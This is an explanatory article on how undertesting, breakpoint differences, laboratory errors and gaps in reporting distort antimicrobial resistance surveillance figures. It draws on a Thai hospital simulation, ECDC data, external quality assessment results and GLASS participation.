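Nobody's bacteria had changed, yet the resistance percentage rose by 13 points and the incidence fell by 75%.

The 57% follows from the other figures. The full records contain 868 patients with resistant *E. coli*, which is an incidence of 9.5, so each point of incidence represents about 91 patients.

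- Community-origin: 0.8 × 91 = 73 resistant infections, and 73 / 0.42 = 174 infections in all
- Hospital-origin: 1.7 × 91 = 155 resistant infections, and 155 / 0.70 = 221 infections in all
- Together: (73 + 155) / (174 + 221) = 228 / 395 = 58%

The small difference from 57% comes from rounding. Hospital-origin infections rose from 23% to 56% of the total. Community-origin infections almost vanish because the first culture finds nearly all of them. Patients who become infected in hospital have often had an earlier culture for some other reason, so their *E. coli* is more likely to turn up in a later culture, which the simulation keeps.

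The change in mix alone would have raised the overall percentage from 44% to 48%, with resistance among hospital-origin infections still at 53%. With the old mix, a rise in hospital-origin resistance to 70% would also have raised the overall percentage to about 48%. Together, the two changes add far more than the sum of their separate effects, about eight points, because the higher percentage now applies to more than half of the infections instead of a quarter.

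The rise from 53% to 70% has much to do with earlier antibiotic treatment. Among patients with hospital-origin *E. coli*, 30% had a resistant strain if the hospital took their blood within a day of starting an injected antibiotic, compared with 79% if it took the blood later in the treatment. Deleting first cultures shifts the balance towards patients tested late. Part of the gap is real, however. The patients tested late had typically been in hospital for 10.5 days, compared with 5 days for the others, and had received antibiotics for 7.5 days. Both make it more likely that a patient picks up a resistant strain.

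The effect was not peculiar to *E. coli*. For the other four kinds of bacteria that Lim and colleagues examined, the percentage rose even more:

| Bacteria and resistance | Resistance percentage, all cultures | Rise with 10% of first episodes | Hospital-origin share, all cultures | Change in resistant infections per 100,000 tested patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, third-generation cephalosporins | 44% | 13 points | 23% | −17% |
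| *K. pneumoniae*, third-generation cephalosporins | 51% | 24 points | 46% | +71% |
| *S. aureus*, meticillin | 23% | 20 points | 31% | +108% |
| *P. aeruginosa*, carbapenems | 28% | 15 points | 62% | +132% |
| *Acinetobacter*, carbapenems | 65% | 16 points | 76% | +147% |

The bias also affects the rate per tested patient in the last column, which requires sample-based data. In the simulation, about 25,000 patients still had a culture, 31% of the original number. Only 26% of the resistant *E. coli* infections remained, so the rate fell. About 77% of the resistant *Acinetobacter* infections remained, because most of them begin in hospital, so the rate more than doubled. Lim and colleagues still recommend this rate for countries that test little, because they think it will probably shift less than the incidence in the population. Their *E. coli* results support this, but for *Acinetobacter*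 the rate is also badly wrong.

These numbers come from one hospital, and Lim and colleagues warn that the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The simulation also deleted first cultures at random, which is why resistance among community-origin infections stayed at 42%. If doctors instead reserved cultures for patients who were doing badly, that figure would probably rise too, especially where people take antibiotics at home before going to hospital, so 13 points may be too low. But the doctors in Ubon Ratchathani knew the results of the first cultures when they ordered repeats, so the patients they cultured again may not resemble patients whom other hospitals culture late.

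The starting figure of 44% resistance is probably biased too. Of the patients who began a course of injected antibiotics lasting at least four days, a rough sign of severe infection, only 44% had a blood culture within a day of starting. The share was 80% in internal medicine and children's wards but 14% in surgery, orthopaedics and the other wards. Some surgical patients may have been getting antibiotics to prevent infection, so the true gap between the wards is probably smaller.

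Reports from other countries tend to warn of the bias without measuring it. In *Prevalence of Antimicrobial Resistance in Gram-Negative Bacteria Bloodstream Infections in Peru* (2023), researchers collected far fewer isolates than they expected, and a parallel check showed that Peruvian hospitals underuse blood cultures. They caution that this may have inflated their estimates of resistance and mortality, and that Peru's national surveillance has the same problem.

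A provincial hospital in Cambodia found that 74% of *E. coli* from blood resisted ceftriaxone in 2020–2022, according to *Antimicrobial resistance in bloodstream isolates of Escherichia coli and Staphylococcus aureus* (2025). In the 2022 data reported to GLASS, resistance to third-generation cephalosporins was also 74% for Cambodia as a whole, compared with 53% for Laos and 34% for Thailand. A bias of 13 points would account for only a third of the gap between Cambodia and Thailand. The real bias could be larger or smaller, and estimating it would require comparable culture rates for both countries.

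### Differences in testing within Europe

European hospitals also differ greatly in how often they culture blood. ECDC collects the *blood culture rate*, the number of blood culture sets per 1,000 patient-days, where a set is normally the blood from one needle puncture. The last column of this table converts ECDC's rates for 2024 into the number of patient-days for each set taken:

| Country | Blood culture sets per 1,000 patient-days | Patient-days per set |
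|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 12.2 | 82 |
| Latvia | 20.1 | 50 |
| Romania | 32.9 | 30 |
| Poland | 57.7 | 17 |
| France | 61.5 | 16 |
| Sweden | 112.4 | 9 |
| Denmark | 265.8 | 4 |
| Spain | 588.1 | 1.7 |

Four countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, have no figure. ECDC warns that the definitions of a set and a patient-day may differ between and within countries. The Spanish figure can hardly be right, because it implies that patients average about three sets in a five-day stay, even counting those admitted for hip replacements. Perhaps some Spanish hospitals count bottles rather than sets, or count patient-days differently.

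Counting bottles instead of sets would roughly double a country's rate, since a set usually fills two bottles, but it would not explain why Denmark's rate is 22 times Bulgaria's. Six of the 26 countries with data report rates below 26, the level at which the Thai hospital's *E. coli* percentage was 13 points too high. The comparison is rough, because Lim and colleagues counted single samples rather than sets, and because a hospital with many uninfected long-stay patients needs fewer cultures per patient-day. Still, the bias is probably present in European data.

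ECDC finds generally higher resistance in the south, centre and east of Europe. Many central and eastern countries culture little, so their resistance percentages may be somewhat too high. Undertesting is a poor explanation for the higher percentages in southern Europe, where Portugal reports 205.1 blood culture sets per 1,000 patient-days and Italy 65.7. It also cannot explain a high reported incidence anywhere, because missed infections lower that figure. A country that tests rarely but still reports many resistant infections per 100,000 people probably has an even higher true incidence.

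Changes in testing also distort trends. Lim and colleagues cite European data for 2015 showing 6.7 blood culture sets per 1,000 patient-days in Latvia and 86.5 in France. By 2024 the Latvian rate had tripled and the French rate had fallen by more than a quarter. If those changes are real, Latvian resistance percentages should have drifted down and incidences up, even if the bacteria did not change. Thailand has seen a much larger shift, with the hospital in Ubon Ratchathani using 5,235 blood culture bottles in 1995 and 56,719 in 2015.

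The EU's 2030 targets are incidences, so a government that persuades doctors to test more will find more resistant infections and move further from the targets. Across the EU, the incidence of cephalosporin-resistant *E. coli* was 5.9% higher in 2024 than in 2019. ECDC found no statistically significant trend, and a modest increase in testing could produce a rise of that size. But more testing should raise all three target indicators, and MRSA fell by 20.4% while carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* rose by 61%, so testing habits alone are unlikely to explain either of those changes.

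### Selective testing of last-resort drugs

Selective testing inflates some laboratories' carbapenem figures, and it matters even more for the newest antibiotics, such as cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam. Doctors keep these drugs, which WHO classes as "Reserve", for infections that resist carbapenems. Because hardly any patients will receive them, few laboratories have reason to test every isolate against them.

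Suppose a country has 100 carbapenem-resistant isolates, of which 10 also resist ceftazidime-avibactam. If laboratories test them all, they find 10% resistance. If they test only 20, from patients for whom nothing else has worked, they might find 8 of the 10 resistant isolates and report 40%. A reader who knows that 80 isolates were untested can tell that the true percentage lies between 8%, if none of those 80 is resistant, and 88%, if all of them are.

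ECDC began a trial collection of these results in 2024. It reports them only for carbapenem-resistant isolates. It also publishes the number of isolates without a result, and warns that the percentage is probably inflated when many results are missing. ECDC generally drops its usual minimum of 20 isolates for these drugs, so some of the national percentages are based on very few patients.

In spring 2025, the Danish National Food Institute surveyed 269 laboratories for ECDC to find out how they choose which isolates to test. In 84% of them, the criteria included a fairly broad rule, such as testing all blood isolates, all isolates already found resistant to carbapenems, or all isolates with certain resistance enzymes. ECDC concluded that most laboratories select isolates in a way that would allow a European analysis, but it did not publish one for 2024 because too many countries had sent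 no data.

For older drugs, ECDC gives a simpler warning by adding a footnote to a country's incidence figure if laboratories tested fewer than 90% of the isolates against that drug or drug group.

### Ways to reduce the bias

The most direct remedy is to culture more patients before treatment starts. It is also the most expensive, and funding laboratories is not enough if doctors do not send samples. *Insights of SEDRIC* notes that the British government has put more than £500 million into blood culture capacity in poorer countries through its Fleming Fund. The review by Lim and colleagues recommends that health insurance pay for the tests and that laboratories work more closely with doctors so that they trust the results.

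Publishing the culture rate next to the resistance figures takes very little work, because hospitals already know how many cultures they take and how many days their patients stay. Readers can then see which figures to distrust, although publishing the rate does not correct them. EARS-Net already does this, and stricter definitions would make its rates more useful. Lim and colleagues propose a second indicator, the share of patients starting at least four days of injected antibiotics who have a culture within a day of the start. In their simulation, this share fell from 44% to 6%. Unlike the culture rate, it can be split into patients treated on arrival and patients treated later. But hospitals must link their pharmacy and laboratory records to calculate it, which many cannot easily do.

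The same link would let hospitals report resistance separately for patients with and without earlier antibiotics. Tuberculosis programmes have long similarly chosen the first treatment according to resistance in patients who have never had tuberculosis drugs. The method worked well for *E. coli* in the simulation. With 90% of first episodes missing, resistance among patients cultured at the start of treatment fell only from 30% to 26%, while resistance among all hospital-origin infections rose by 17 percentage points.

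Separate reporting worked less well for other bacteria. For *K. pneumoniae* the percentage among patients cultured at the start rose from 37% to 54%, and for carbapenem-resistant *P. aeruginosa* it rose from 12% to 38%. The hospital's records also did not include antibiotics taken before admission. Separate reporting therefore removes part of the bias in the percentage, but it cannot recover the missed infections that make the incidence too low. EARS-Net cannot currently use this method because its records have no field for treatment.

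ACORN, short for A Clinically Oriented Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance Network, starts from patients instead of laboratory results. Staff look for people with signs of a particular illness, such as sepsis or pneumonia, and record clinical details alongside the laboratory results. This makes the data less dependent on each doctor's testing habits. It also shows how well a treatment would work for everyone with that illness, whichever bacterium is responsible. For example, if 60 of 100 sepsis patients have *E. coli* and the other 40 have *S. aureus*, a drug combination that works against 42 of the *E. coli* strains and 30 of the *S. aureus* strains covers 72% of patients.

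That figure is much more useful to a doctor than two separate resistance percentages. But the approach needs trained staff and good clinical records, and most hospitals in poorer countries do not keep those records electronically. In their review, Lim and colleagues counted 49 international networks that monitor resistance in such countries, and 39 of them still relied on samples that doctors had sent for patient care. Even clinically oriented surveillance underestimates incidence if too few patients have samples cultured.

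*Lot quality assurance sampling* saves money by answering a narrower question. The method comes from factories, where an inspector tests a few items and accepts or rejects the whole batch. In resistance surveillance, a team tests a fixed number of isolates and checks only whether the number of resistant ones reaches a limit. Suppose a guideline committee would keep a drug at 10% resistance and drop it at 30%. The team tests 30 isolates and calls resistance high if six or more are resistant. The binomial distribution gives the chance of a "high" result:

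- True resistance 10%: 7%
- True resistance 20%: 57%
- True resistance 30%: 92%

The team will seldom be wrong at either end, but at 20% it is about as likely to be wrong as right. It also gets no precise percentage, so it could not track a rise from 12% to 18%. In their review, Lim and colleagues judge the method feasible in poorer countries and cheaper than surveillance of a whole population. AMR Insights' *Rethinking Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance* cites another study that calls it "feasible, sensitive, and affordable".

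If the team takes 30 isolates from the hospital's existing collection, the sample will have the same bias, because it comes from the same selected patients. To remove the bias, the team has to culture every patient with suspected sepsis, before treatment, until it has 30 isolates. The hospital in Ubon Ratchathani found about one patient a day with *E. coli* in the blood, so this would take about a month there. A hospital with a tenth as many cases would need about ten months.

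Point-prevalence surveys, which cover many hospitals at one point in time, face the same shortage of cases. Trained teams screen all the patients in each hospital by the same rules, which makes the results easy to compare between places. But on a single day, even the large Thai hospital would contribute only about one new *E. coli* bloodstream infection, so a national survey needs many hospitals or has to include other kinds of infection. A 2019 survey of six Indonesian hospitals, reported in *Aetiology and Antibiotic Susceptibility of Common Bacterial Infections in Hospitalised Patients* (2026), found very high resistance, but for some bacteria the numbers were too small for firm conclusions.

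Urine is far easier to collect than blood and more often contains bacteria. If resistance is similar in both, countries could use urine to estimate resistance in bloodstream infections. In *Antimicrobial resistance in commensal opportunistic pathogens isolated from non-sterile sites*, Vihta, Gordon and colleagues (2021) compared resistance in 8,102 *E. coli* bloodstream infections and 322,087 urinary infections in Oxfordshire between 1998 and 2018. The two resistance percentages for a given drug and year were within ten percentage points of each other in 109 of 132 comparisons (83%), with resistance usually slightly higher in blood.

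Catteau, Mertens and Catry (2019), in *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control*, found much the same in Belgian hospital laboratories in 2017. *E. coli* from urine was slightly less resistant than *E. coli* from blood, and resistance in *K. pneumoniae* hardly differed between urine and blood.

The match was weaker in the places that most need a substitute. When Vihta and colleagues compared *E. coli* from blood and urine in three smaller datasets, the resistance percentages were within ten points of each other in 64% of comparisons in Thailand, 50% in Laos and 39% in Cambodia. Some of the disagreement must be due to chance, because some yearly figures were based on as few as five isolates.

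Vihta and colleagues also sorted the percentages into four bands, and by this measure blood and urine agreed in 90% of the Cambodian comparisons and all of the Laotian ones. But the top band covers everything above 20%, so 25% resistance in urine and 70% in blood would count as agreement. Where resistance is high, agreement by band is therefore weak evidence that urine can replace blood.

Urine samples also overrepresent difficult cases. If doctors mainly send urine from patients whose antibiotic tablets have failed, resistance rates from urine will be too high for the same reason as those from blood, and the two could agree while both are wrong. Vivli's *Rethinking AMR sampling* proposes comparing blood with other samples across more countries, using data from drug companies. To test for a shared bias, researchers would also need cultures taken from patients before any treatment.

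## Whether laboratories give the same answer

Even if every hospital cultured every patient, the published figures could still be wrong, because two laboratories can test the same isolate and report different results. One may identify the wrong species or measure the wrong MIC. They may compare the same MIC with different breakpoints, or one may test an antibiotic that the other leaves out. More careful bench work prevents wrong measurements, but not differences in breakpoints or choice of antibiotics.

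In June 2025 the Danish National Food Institute sent the same strain of *K. pneumoniae* to hundreds of European laboratories. The strain makes NDM-1, a carbapenemase, and its meropenem MIC is 16 mg/L. EUCAST classes anything above 8 mg/L as resistant, so the correct result is R. But MIC tests are reproducible only to within one doubling (Rantakokko-Jalava, Holmgaard and Haugan, 2026, *How to use Quality control to increase AST quality in your lab?*). A laboratory that does everything correctly can therefore get 8 mg/L and report an I. ECDC will then count the isolate as carbapenem-resistant only if the laboratory finds it resistant to imipenem.

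The choice of antibiotics matters just as much for this strain. Gentamicin and tobramycin are both aminoglycosides, but the strain is susceptible to gentamicin (MIC 0.5 mg/L) and resistant to tobramycin (MIC above 8 mg/L). A laboratory that tests only gentamicin will miss the resistance. *External Quality Assessment (EQA) of laboratories* (Helwigh and Rebelo, 2025) reports that in Italy only 8 of 196 laboratories tested the strain against all 23 antibiotics on the list.

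### Two sets of breakpoints

Outside Europe, many laboratories use breakpoints from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), an American organisation, instead of EUCAST's. Both bodies consider which MICs are normal for a species, how much of the drug reaches the infection and how patients fare, but their breakpoints can still differ, for example because they assume different doses.

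Suppose the gentamicin MIC of the woman's *E. coli* is 4 mg/L. CLSI lowered its gentamicin limits in 2022, for the edition of its tables published in 2023, so her result depends on both the organisation and the edition:

| Breakpoint table | S | I | R | Result for an MIC of 4 mg/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLSI, 32nd edition (2022) | 4 or less | 8 | 16 or more | S |
| CLSI, 33rd edition (2023) | 2 or less | 4 | 8 or more | I |
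| EUCAST, version 15.0 (2025) | 2 or less | none | above 2 | R |

All three laboratories would have measured the MIC correctly. The letter I does not mean the same thing under every standard, since CLSI still uses it for "intermediate". An S can also depend on conditions that the letter does not show. For example, since 2020 EUCAST has advised doctors to combine aminoglycosides with another active drug in serious infections with *E. coli* and several other species.

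How much the resistance percentage changes depends on how many isolates have an MIC between the limits. Suppose a country tests 1,000 *E. coli* isolates for gentamicin resistance. The MIC is 2 mg/L or less in 880 isolates, 4 mg/L in 40, 8 mg/L in 30, and 16 mg/L or more in 50.

- CLSI, 32nd edition: 50 / 1,000 = 5% resistant
- CLSI, 33rd edition: (30 + 50) / 1,000 = 8% resistant
- EUCAST, version 15.0: (40 + 30 + 50) / 1,000 = 12% resistant

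Two neighbouring countries with identical bacteria could therefore report resistance rates of 5% and 12%. EARS-Net reduced this problem by accepting only EUCAST criteria from the 2019 data onward. Before then, ECDC encouraged countries to use EUCAST but also accepted other criteria, so some of the change in older European trends may come from countries switching criteria. The EU's targets avoid this problem because their baseline is 2019.

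GLASS accepts results based on either EUCAST or CLSI breakpoints, since many of its countries use CLSI. Requiring EUCAST, as EARS-Net does, would force these countries to change their methods or stay out. But accepting both means that some differences between countries in GLASS come from the use of different breakpoints. WHO cannot remove these differences from the totals, because a total of resistant infections does not show how many MICs were close to the breakpoint.

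### Revised breakpoints and the new meaning of "I"

EUCAST publishes a new edition of its tables every year, so breakpoints can change even within one system. A committee usually lowers a breakpoint because evidence suggests that the usual dose fails against strains it used to class as susceptible. The revision can help patients but distort the trend in measured resistance. In the gentamicin example, CLSI's revision would raise the country's resistance from 5% to 8% without any change in its bacteria.

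A sudden jump gives analysts a reason to look for a change of method, but laboratories don't all switch at once. If half adopted the new limits in 2023 and the rest in 2024, reported resistance would go from 5% to 6.5% to 8%, which looks much like a real increase. Helwigh and Rebelo found such a delay in Italy. By summer 2025, 167 of the 199 laboratories used EUCAST's current edition, 23 the previous one, 2 the one before that and 7 some other version.

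In 2019 EUCAST also changed the meaning of I from "intermediate" to "susceptible, increased exposure". Adding I and R and reporting the sum as "non-susceptible" was reasonable under the old definition, but the sum now includes infections that the drug should cure at a higher dose.

For some drugs, EUCAST changed the limits as well as the name. It now classes *S. aureus* as S for ciprofloxacin only if the MIC is 0.001 mg/L or less, and as R if it is above 2 mg/L. Almost no isolate has an MIC as low as the S limit. EUCAST sets it there so that laboratories report ordinary strains as I and doctors know to give the high dose. The *S. aureus* strain in the 2025 exercise had an MIC of 0.5 mg/L or less and no known resistance to the drug, so the correct answer was I.

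Suppose a laboratory has 100 *S. aureus* isolates, 10 with a ciprofloxacin MIC above 2 mg/L and 90 with an MIC of 0.5. If its old table counted everything up to 1 mg/L as S, the results would change as follows:

| | Old table | New table |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10% | 10% |
| I and R together | 10% | 100% |

An analyst who kept adding I and R together would report that every isolate had become non-susceptible. Switching from I and R together to R alone would instead make resistance appear to fall. If 10% of a country's *K. pneumoniae* were R for meropenem and 3% were I, the published figure would drop from 13% to 10%. The new definition does not affect a series that has always counted only R.

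ECDC counts only R, with one main exception. For *S. pneumoniae* and penicillin it counts I and R together, which should capture isolates with an MIC above 0.06 mg/L. It calls these isolates "penicillin non-wild-type" rather than resistant, because a higher dose of penicillin can still work against many of them.

Since 2021, EUCAST has also had separate meningitis breakpoints for some drugs and species. ECDC asks countries to use the non-meningitis breakpoints even for isolates from cerebrospinal fluid, but it accepts the S, I or R results they report and cannot tell which breakpoints a laboratory used. This has little effect on the totals because few isolates come from cerebrospinal fluid.

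### How external quality assessment works

To find out how often laboratories get the wrong result, an organiser can send them all the same bacteria and compare their answers with a known one. This is *external quality assessment*. The National Food Institute, part of the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), runs the yearly EARS-Net exercise. Every laboratory that supplies EARS-Net data may take part, according to the DTU National Food Institute's *EARS-Net EQA*. The exercise has six steps:

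1. The institute chooses six strains from its collection, partly for their resistance patterns.
2. It establishes the right answers with its own tests, and reference laboratories in Sweden and Australia check them. It also sequences the strains' DNA to look for known resistance genes.
3. It sends swabs with the strains to a coordinator in each country, who passes them on to the laboratories.
4. Each laboratory identifies the species and tests the strains with its usual methods, as if they came from patients with bloodstream infections.
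5. The laboratory enters its results on a website. It can add MICs or the sizes of the clear rings, but the institute scores only the letters.
6. The institute compares the letters with the right answers and informs each laboratory of its score.

Calling a resistant strain susceptible is a *very major error*, because a doctor might choose a drug that does not work. Calling a susceptible strain resistant is a *major error*, which can lead a doctor to use a last-resort drug unnecessarily. The score also depends on how difficult the result is. A result is "difficult" if doubling or halving the MIC would change its category, if it falls in a range that EUCAST considers technically uncertain, or if EUCAST has recently changed the breakpoint.

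| Laboratory's answer | Points if easy | Points if difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 4 |
| S or I instead of R (very major error) | −4 | −1 |
| R instead of S or I (major error) | −3 | 0 |
| S instead of I, or I instead of S | −1 | 2 |

A laboratory that confuses S with I loses points, but the published accuracy figures still count its answer as correct. In the Italian results, for example, 12,516 correct answers, 468 major errors and 442 very major errors add up to all 13,426 answers, so there is no separate category for confusing S with I. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well laboratories separate R from everything else. That suits ECDC, which counts only R for most drugs, but the figures don't measure how well laboratories apply the new definition of I.

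### The 2025 results

The institute sent strains to 977 laboratories in 29 countries, and 895 of them (91.6%) returned results, according to ECDC's *‘Summary report on EARS-Net EQA 2025’ published* (2026). The laboratories identified the species correctly in 4,917 of 4,932 answers. Of 56,924 susceptibility results, 94.4% were correct, 3.0% were very major errors and 2.6% were major errors.

The average hides large differences between antibiotics. The exercise covered 86 combinations of strain and antibiotic, and at least 95% of the answers were correct for 68 of them. For seven combinations, 80% or fewer were correct. National results give an idea of which drugs cause the trouble. Italy had 199 participating laboratories, more than a fifth of the total, and 93.2% of their answers were correct. Accuracy by strain was as follows:

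| Strain | Correct species | Correct susceptibility results |
|---|---|---|
| *S. aureus* | 100% | 97.9% |
| *Acinetobacter*, second strain | 100% | 96.4% |
| *S. pneumoniae* | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| *E. coli* | 99.5% | 96.2% |
| *K. pneumoniae* | 99.5% | 88.4% |
| *Acinetobacter*, first strain | 99.0% | 87.1% |

A handful of drugs accounts for many of the errors. The next table shows some of the weakest Italian results:

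| Strain and antibiotic | Right answer | Resistant if MIC is above | Error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K. pneumoniae*, meropenem-vaborbactam | 8 mg/L, S | 8 mg/L | False resistance | 87.4% |
| *K. pneumoniae*, levofloxacin | 1 mg/L, I | 1 mg/L | False resistance | 71.2% |
| *Acinetobacter*, first strain, amikacin | 16 mg/L, R | 8 mg/L | False susceptibility | 60.8% |
| *E. coli*, meropenem-vaborbactam | above 16 mg/L, R | 8 mg/L | False susceptibility | 26.1% |
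| *Acinetobacter*, second strain, colistin | above 4 mg/L, R | 2 mg/L | False susceptibility | 15.9% |
| *E. coli*, meropenem | above 16 mg/L, R | 8 mg/L | False susceptibility | 13.3% |

In the first three rows, a difference of one doubling is enough to change the letter. Helwigh and Rebelo say that normal variation in the tests could explain these errors, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If measurements varied evenly around the right answer, fewer than half would be too high, yet 71% of the levofloxacin answers and 87% of the meropenem-vaborbactam answers were. Either the laboratories' methods consistently give higher MICs than the institute's, or the institute's value is a little low.

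The meropenem-vaborbactam result is especially doubtful. Vaborbactam protects meropenem by blocking some of the enzymes that destroy it, but not NDM-1. Rantakokko-Jalava and colleagues note that it should therefore not improve meropenem's effect on such a strain, even though the official answer was S. The strain's MIC for meropenem alone was 16 mg/L, so a laboratory that answered R may have given a doctor better advice, even though it lost the points.

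The *E. coli* errors are more worrying because all the right answers for this strain were at least two doublings, or 4 mm on a disc test, from the breakpoint, so normal variation should not have changed any letter. Yet 13.3% of the Italian meropenem answers and 9.9% of the imipenem answers missed the resistance. ECDC's rule of taking the most resistant result helps, because a laboratory then misses the carbapenem resistance only if it gets both drugs wrong. If the errors were independent, that would happen in 1.3% of cases (0.133 × 0.099), but the real share is probably higher, since a fault in a laboratory's equipment or procedure can affect both tests.

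Laboratories had difficulty testing almost every strain against cefiderocol, one of the newest drugs. Italian laboratories missed the resistance in about 31% of answers for *E. coli* and 32% for *K. pneumoniae*. EUCAST recommends testing cefiderocol with discs because all the commercial MIC systems have problems with it.

A second check by a reference laboratory would catch few of these mistakes, because the laboratories that make them often have no reason to doubt their results. Of the 82 Italian laboratories with at least one very major error on the *K. pneumoniae* strain, only 13 said they would have sent it for further tests. Rantakokko-Jalava and colleagues recommend that laboratories themselves test directly for a carbapenemase whenever the MIC is above a low screening limit or the ring is smaller than a matching size, even if the result is S or I. This protects the patient, but the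 laboratory may still report S or I to surveillance.

The Nordic countries did slightly better than Italy overall, with scores ranging from 94.3% correct in Finland to 97.4% in Denmark. These gaps are far too small to explain the differences in resistance between European countries. In 2024, the incidence of bloodstream infections with carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* ranged from 0.02 to 20.31 per 100,000 across EU countries.

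Test errors can still distort figures considerably where resistance is rare. Suppose laboratories miss 10% of resistant isolates and call 1% of susceptible isolates resistant, and each country tests 1,000 isolates:

- True resistance 1%: 9 correct and 10 false R results, so the country reports 1.9%
- True resistance 50%: 450 correct and 5 false R results, so the country reports 45.5%

The same error rates nearly double measured resistance in the country with less resistance and lower it by about a tenth in the country with more. These errors make countries look more alike than they are. A country with very little resistance should therefore confirm its rare resistant isolates before it announces an increase.

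The results do not show whether European laboratories are improving. In 2024, 91.7% of answers were correct, according to ECDC's *External quality assessment (EQA) of performance of laboratories*. The rise to 94.4% in 2025 could be real, but that year's exercise used different strains, which may have been easier. Repeated strains are a better test, and the 2024 exercise included an *E. coli* strain that had produced the most errors in both 2022 and 2023, and a *K. pneumoniae* strain that had been difficult in 2023. Laboratories had not become better at testing these strains against beta-lactams, the family that includes penicillins, cephalosporins and carbapenems. ECDC concluded that the 2024 errors showed no systematic tendency to overstate or understate resistance.

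### Why routine results may be better or worse

Some laboratories that reported EARS-Net data for 2024 did not take part in that year's exercise, and 82 of those that received strains in 2025 returned no results. Laboratories short of staff or unsure of their methods may be more likely to drop out, in which case the published accuracy is too high.

Participants also know they are being assessed. They are told to use their routine methods, but the strains arrive in a special package with a deadline two months away. A laboratory can give the work to its best technician or repeat a test that looks odd. It also receives a pure strain, so the exercise does not test whether it would have found the bacteria in a patient's blood.

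The choice of strains has the opposite effect, because the institute selects some for their unusual resistance, while many hospital isolates are susceptible to most drugs and easy to classify. An error rate of 5.6% in the exercise therefore does not mean that 5.6% of the results in EARS-Net are wrong. Organisers could estimate the real rate more accurately by hiding known strains among ordinary patient samples, but this would take far more work, and they would have to keep false results out of patients' records.

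ECDC's gonorrhoea network runs a smaller exercise, which went to 28 laboratories in September 2025. *Euro-GASP external quality assessment scheme for Neisseria gonorrhoeae antimicrobial susceptibility testing* describes the method. The organisers include some strains two or three times in the same set to check whether a laboratory gets the same result each time. They also count how many MICs are within one or two doublings of the most common value. This can reveal a laboratory whose measurements are consistently too high, even if all its S, I and R classifications are right.

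### Laboratories in Asia

In poorer countries, researchers have often had to start by checking whether laboratories have the basic conditions for reliable testing. *Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Gandra, Alvarez-Uria and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight countries in South and Southeast Asia. An assessment of 30 laboratories in Pakistan in 2015 and 2016 found low scores for quality assurance, identifying bacteria and readiness to take part in surveillance. In Cambodia, most of the 28 public hospitals assessed in 2013 and 2014 had no quality management system. Problems included poor training, unreliable electricity and bad reagents.

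These assessments covered equipment and procedures, so they do not give an error rate to compare with Europe's 5.6%. They suggest that errors are more common than in Europe and have more causes. A European laboratory with a new type of panel may misread cefiderocol, but a power cut or a bad batch of discs can spoil the results for every drug. The same review also reports that scores improved in selected Pakistani laboratories after training and mentoring. Of 15 Cambodian laboratories that were reassessed, those that had followed a mentored programme improved too. Thailand, according to the review, already had a good public network of about 1,000 laboratories.

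The Danish institute also helps run EQAsia, a programme that sends test strains to laboratories in Asia. Its tenth round covered *E. coli*, *K. pneumoniae*, *P. aeruginosa* and *S. aureus* (Khan, Al Mir and colleagues, 2025, *10th EQAsia External Quality Assessment trial*). The programme concentrates on national reference laboratories, which usually have better equipment and more specialised staff than hospital laboratories. Even excellent results there would be little evidence of how accurately the hospitals that supply most of the data to GLASS test their samples.

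### Keeping the measurements

Many disagreements over breakpoints would disappear if laboratories sent surveillance networks the MIC as well as the letter S, I or R. In the gentamicin example, an analyst with the 1,000 MICs could apply the 2 mg/L limit to every year and every country and get 12% each time. The analyst could not do this with only the letters assigned under CLSI's 32nd edition, because the 920 isolates marked S would include 40 with an MIC of 4 that could not be identified.

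The size of the ring around a disc can serve the same purpose, because EUCAST and CLSI also publish breakpoints in millimetres. Cusack, Ashley and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of CLSI and EUCAST breakpoint discrepancies on reporting of antimicrobial susceptibility*, used ring sizes from a hospital laboratory in Vientiane, Laos. They classified 714 isolates from 2017 twice, once with each organisation's 2018 breakpoints, without retesting the bacteria.

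Raw values can also reveal poor measurements. Rantakokko-Jalava and colleagues advise laboratories to compare the spread of their own results with the reference distributions on EUCAST's website. If a laboratory's MICs for a common species are mostly one doubling higher than elsewhere, its method is probably at fault. A national institute could run this check throughout the year on isolates from ordinary patients, without anyone knowing in advance which results it would examine. Analysts can also use raw values to apply epidemiological cut-offs, which separate normal strains from those with acquired resistance.

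However, many raw values are only ranges. Automated systems, which did 80% of the Italian tests, often test just a few concentrations of each drug. If the lowest is 4 mg/L and nothing grows, the laboratory can record only "4 or less", and nobody can later apply a limit of 2. Ring sizes are also hard to compare, because they depend on how much antibiotic the disc contains, and EUCAST and CLSI specify different amounts for some drugs. A useful record therefore needs the test method and the range of concentrations as well as the value. For results that exist only as letters, recording the edition of the breakpoint table would at least let analysts find the year a laboratory switched.

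## Where laboratories and reports are missing

In much of the world, nobody measures MICs, because the nearest hospital has no bacteriology laboratory or the laboratory has run out of supplies. Some results that laboratories do produce never reach an international network.

### Which countries report to GLASS

GLASS had data from 25 countries in 2016, its first year of collection, and from 104 in 2023. Three of the 104 are territories or areas that are not WHO members. Among WHO's 194 member states, participation in 2023 varied greatly by region:

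| WHO region | Members that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia | 10 of 11 | 91% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 16 of 21 | 76% |
| Europe | 31 of 53 | 58% |
| Africa | 27 of 47 | 57% |
| Western Pacific | 10 of 27 | 37% |
| Americas | 7 of 35 | 20% |
| All regions | 101 of 194 | 52% |

The other 93 members, 48% of the total, sent no data for that year. According to WHO, the countries that reported have over 70% of the world's population, so the absent ones are smaller on average. But that population figure includes everyone who lives in a reporting country, even if the country's data come from a few hospitals in the capital.

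The African Region does about as well as Europe and nearly three times as well as the Americas, so poverty does not explain the order of the table. One likely reason for the Americas' low figure is that Latin America has had its own network since 1996. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) coordinates this network, now called ReLAVRA+, and PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* describes it as the regional counterpart of GLASS. A country can therefore have years of results and still be missing from the global figures.

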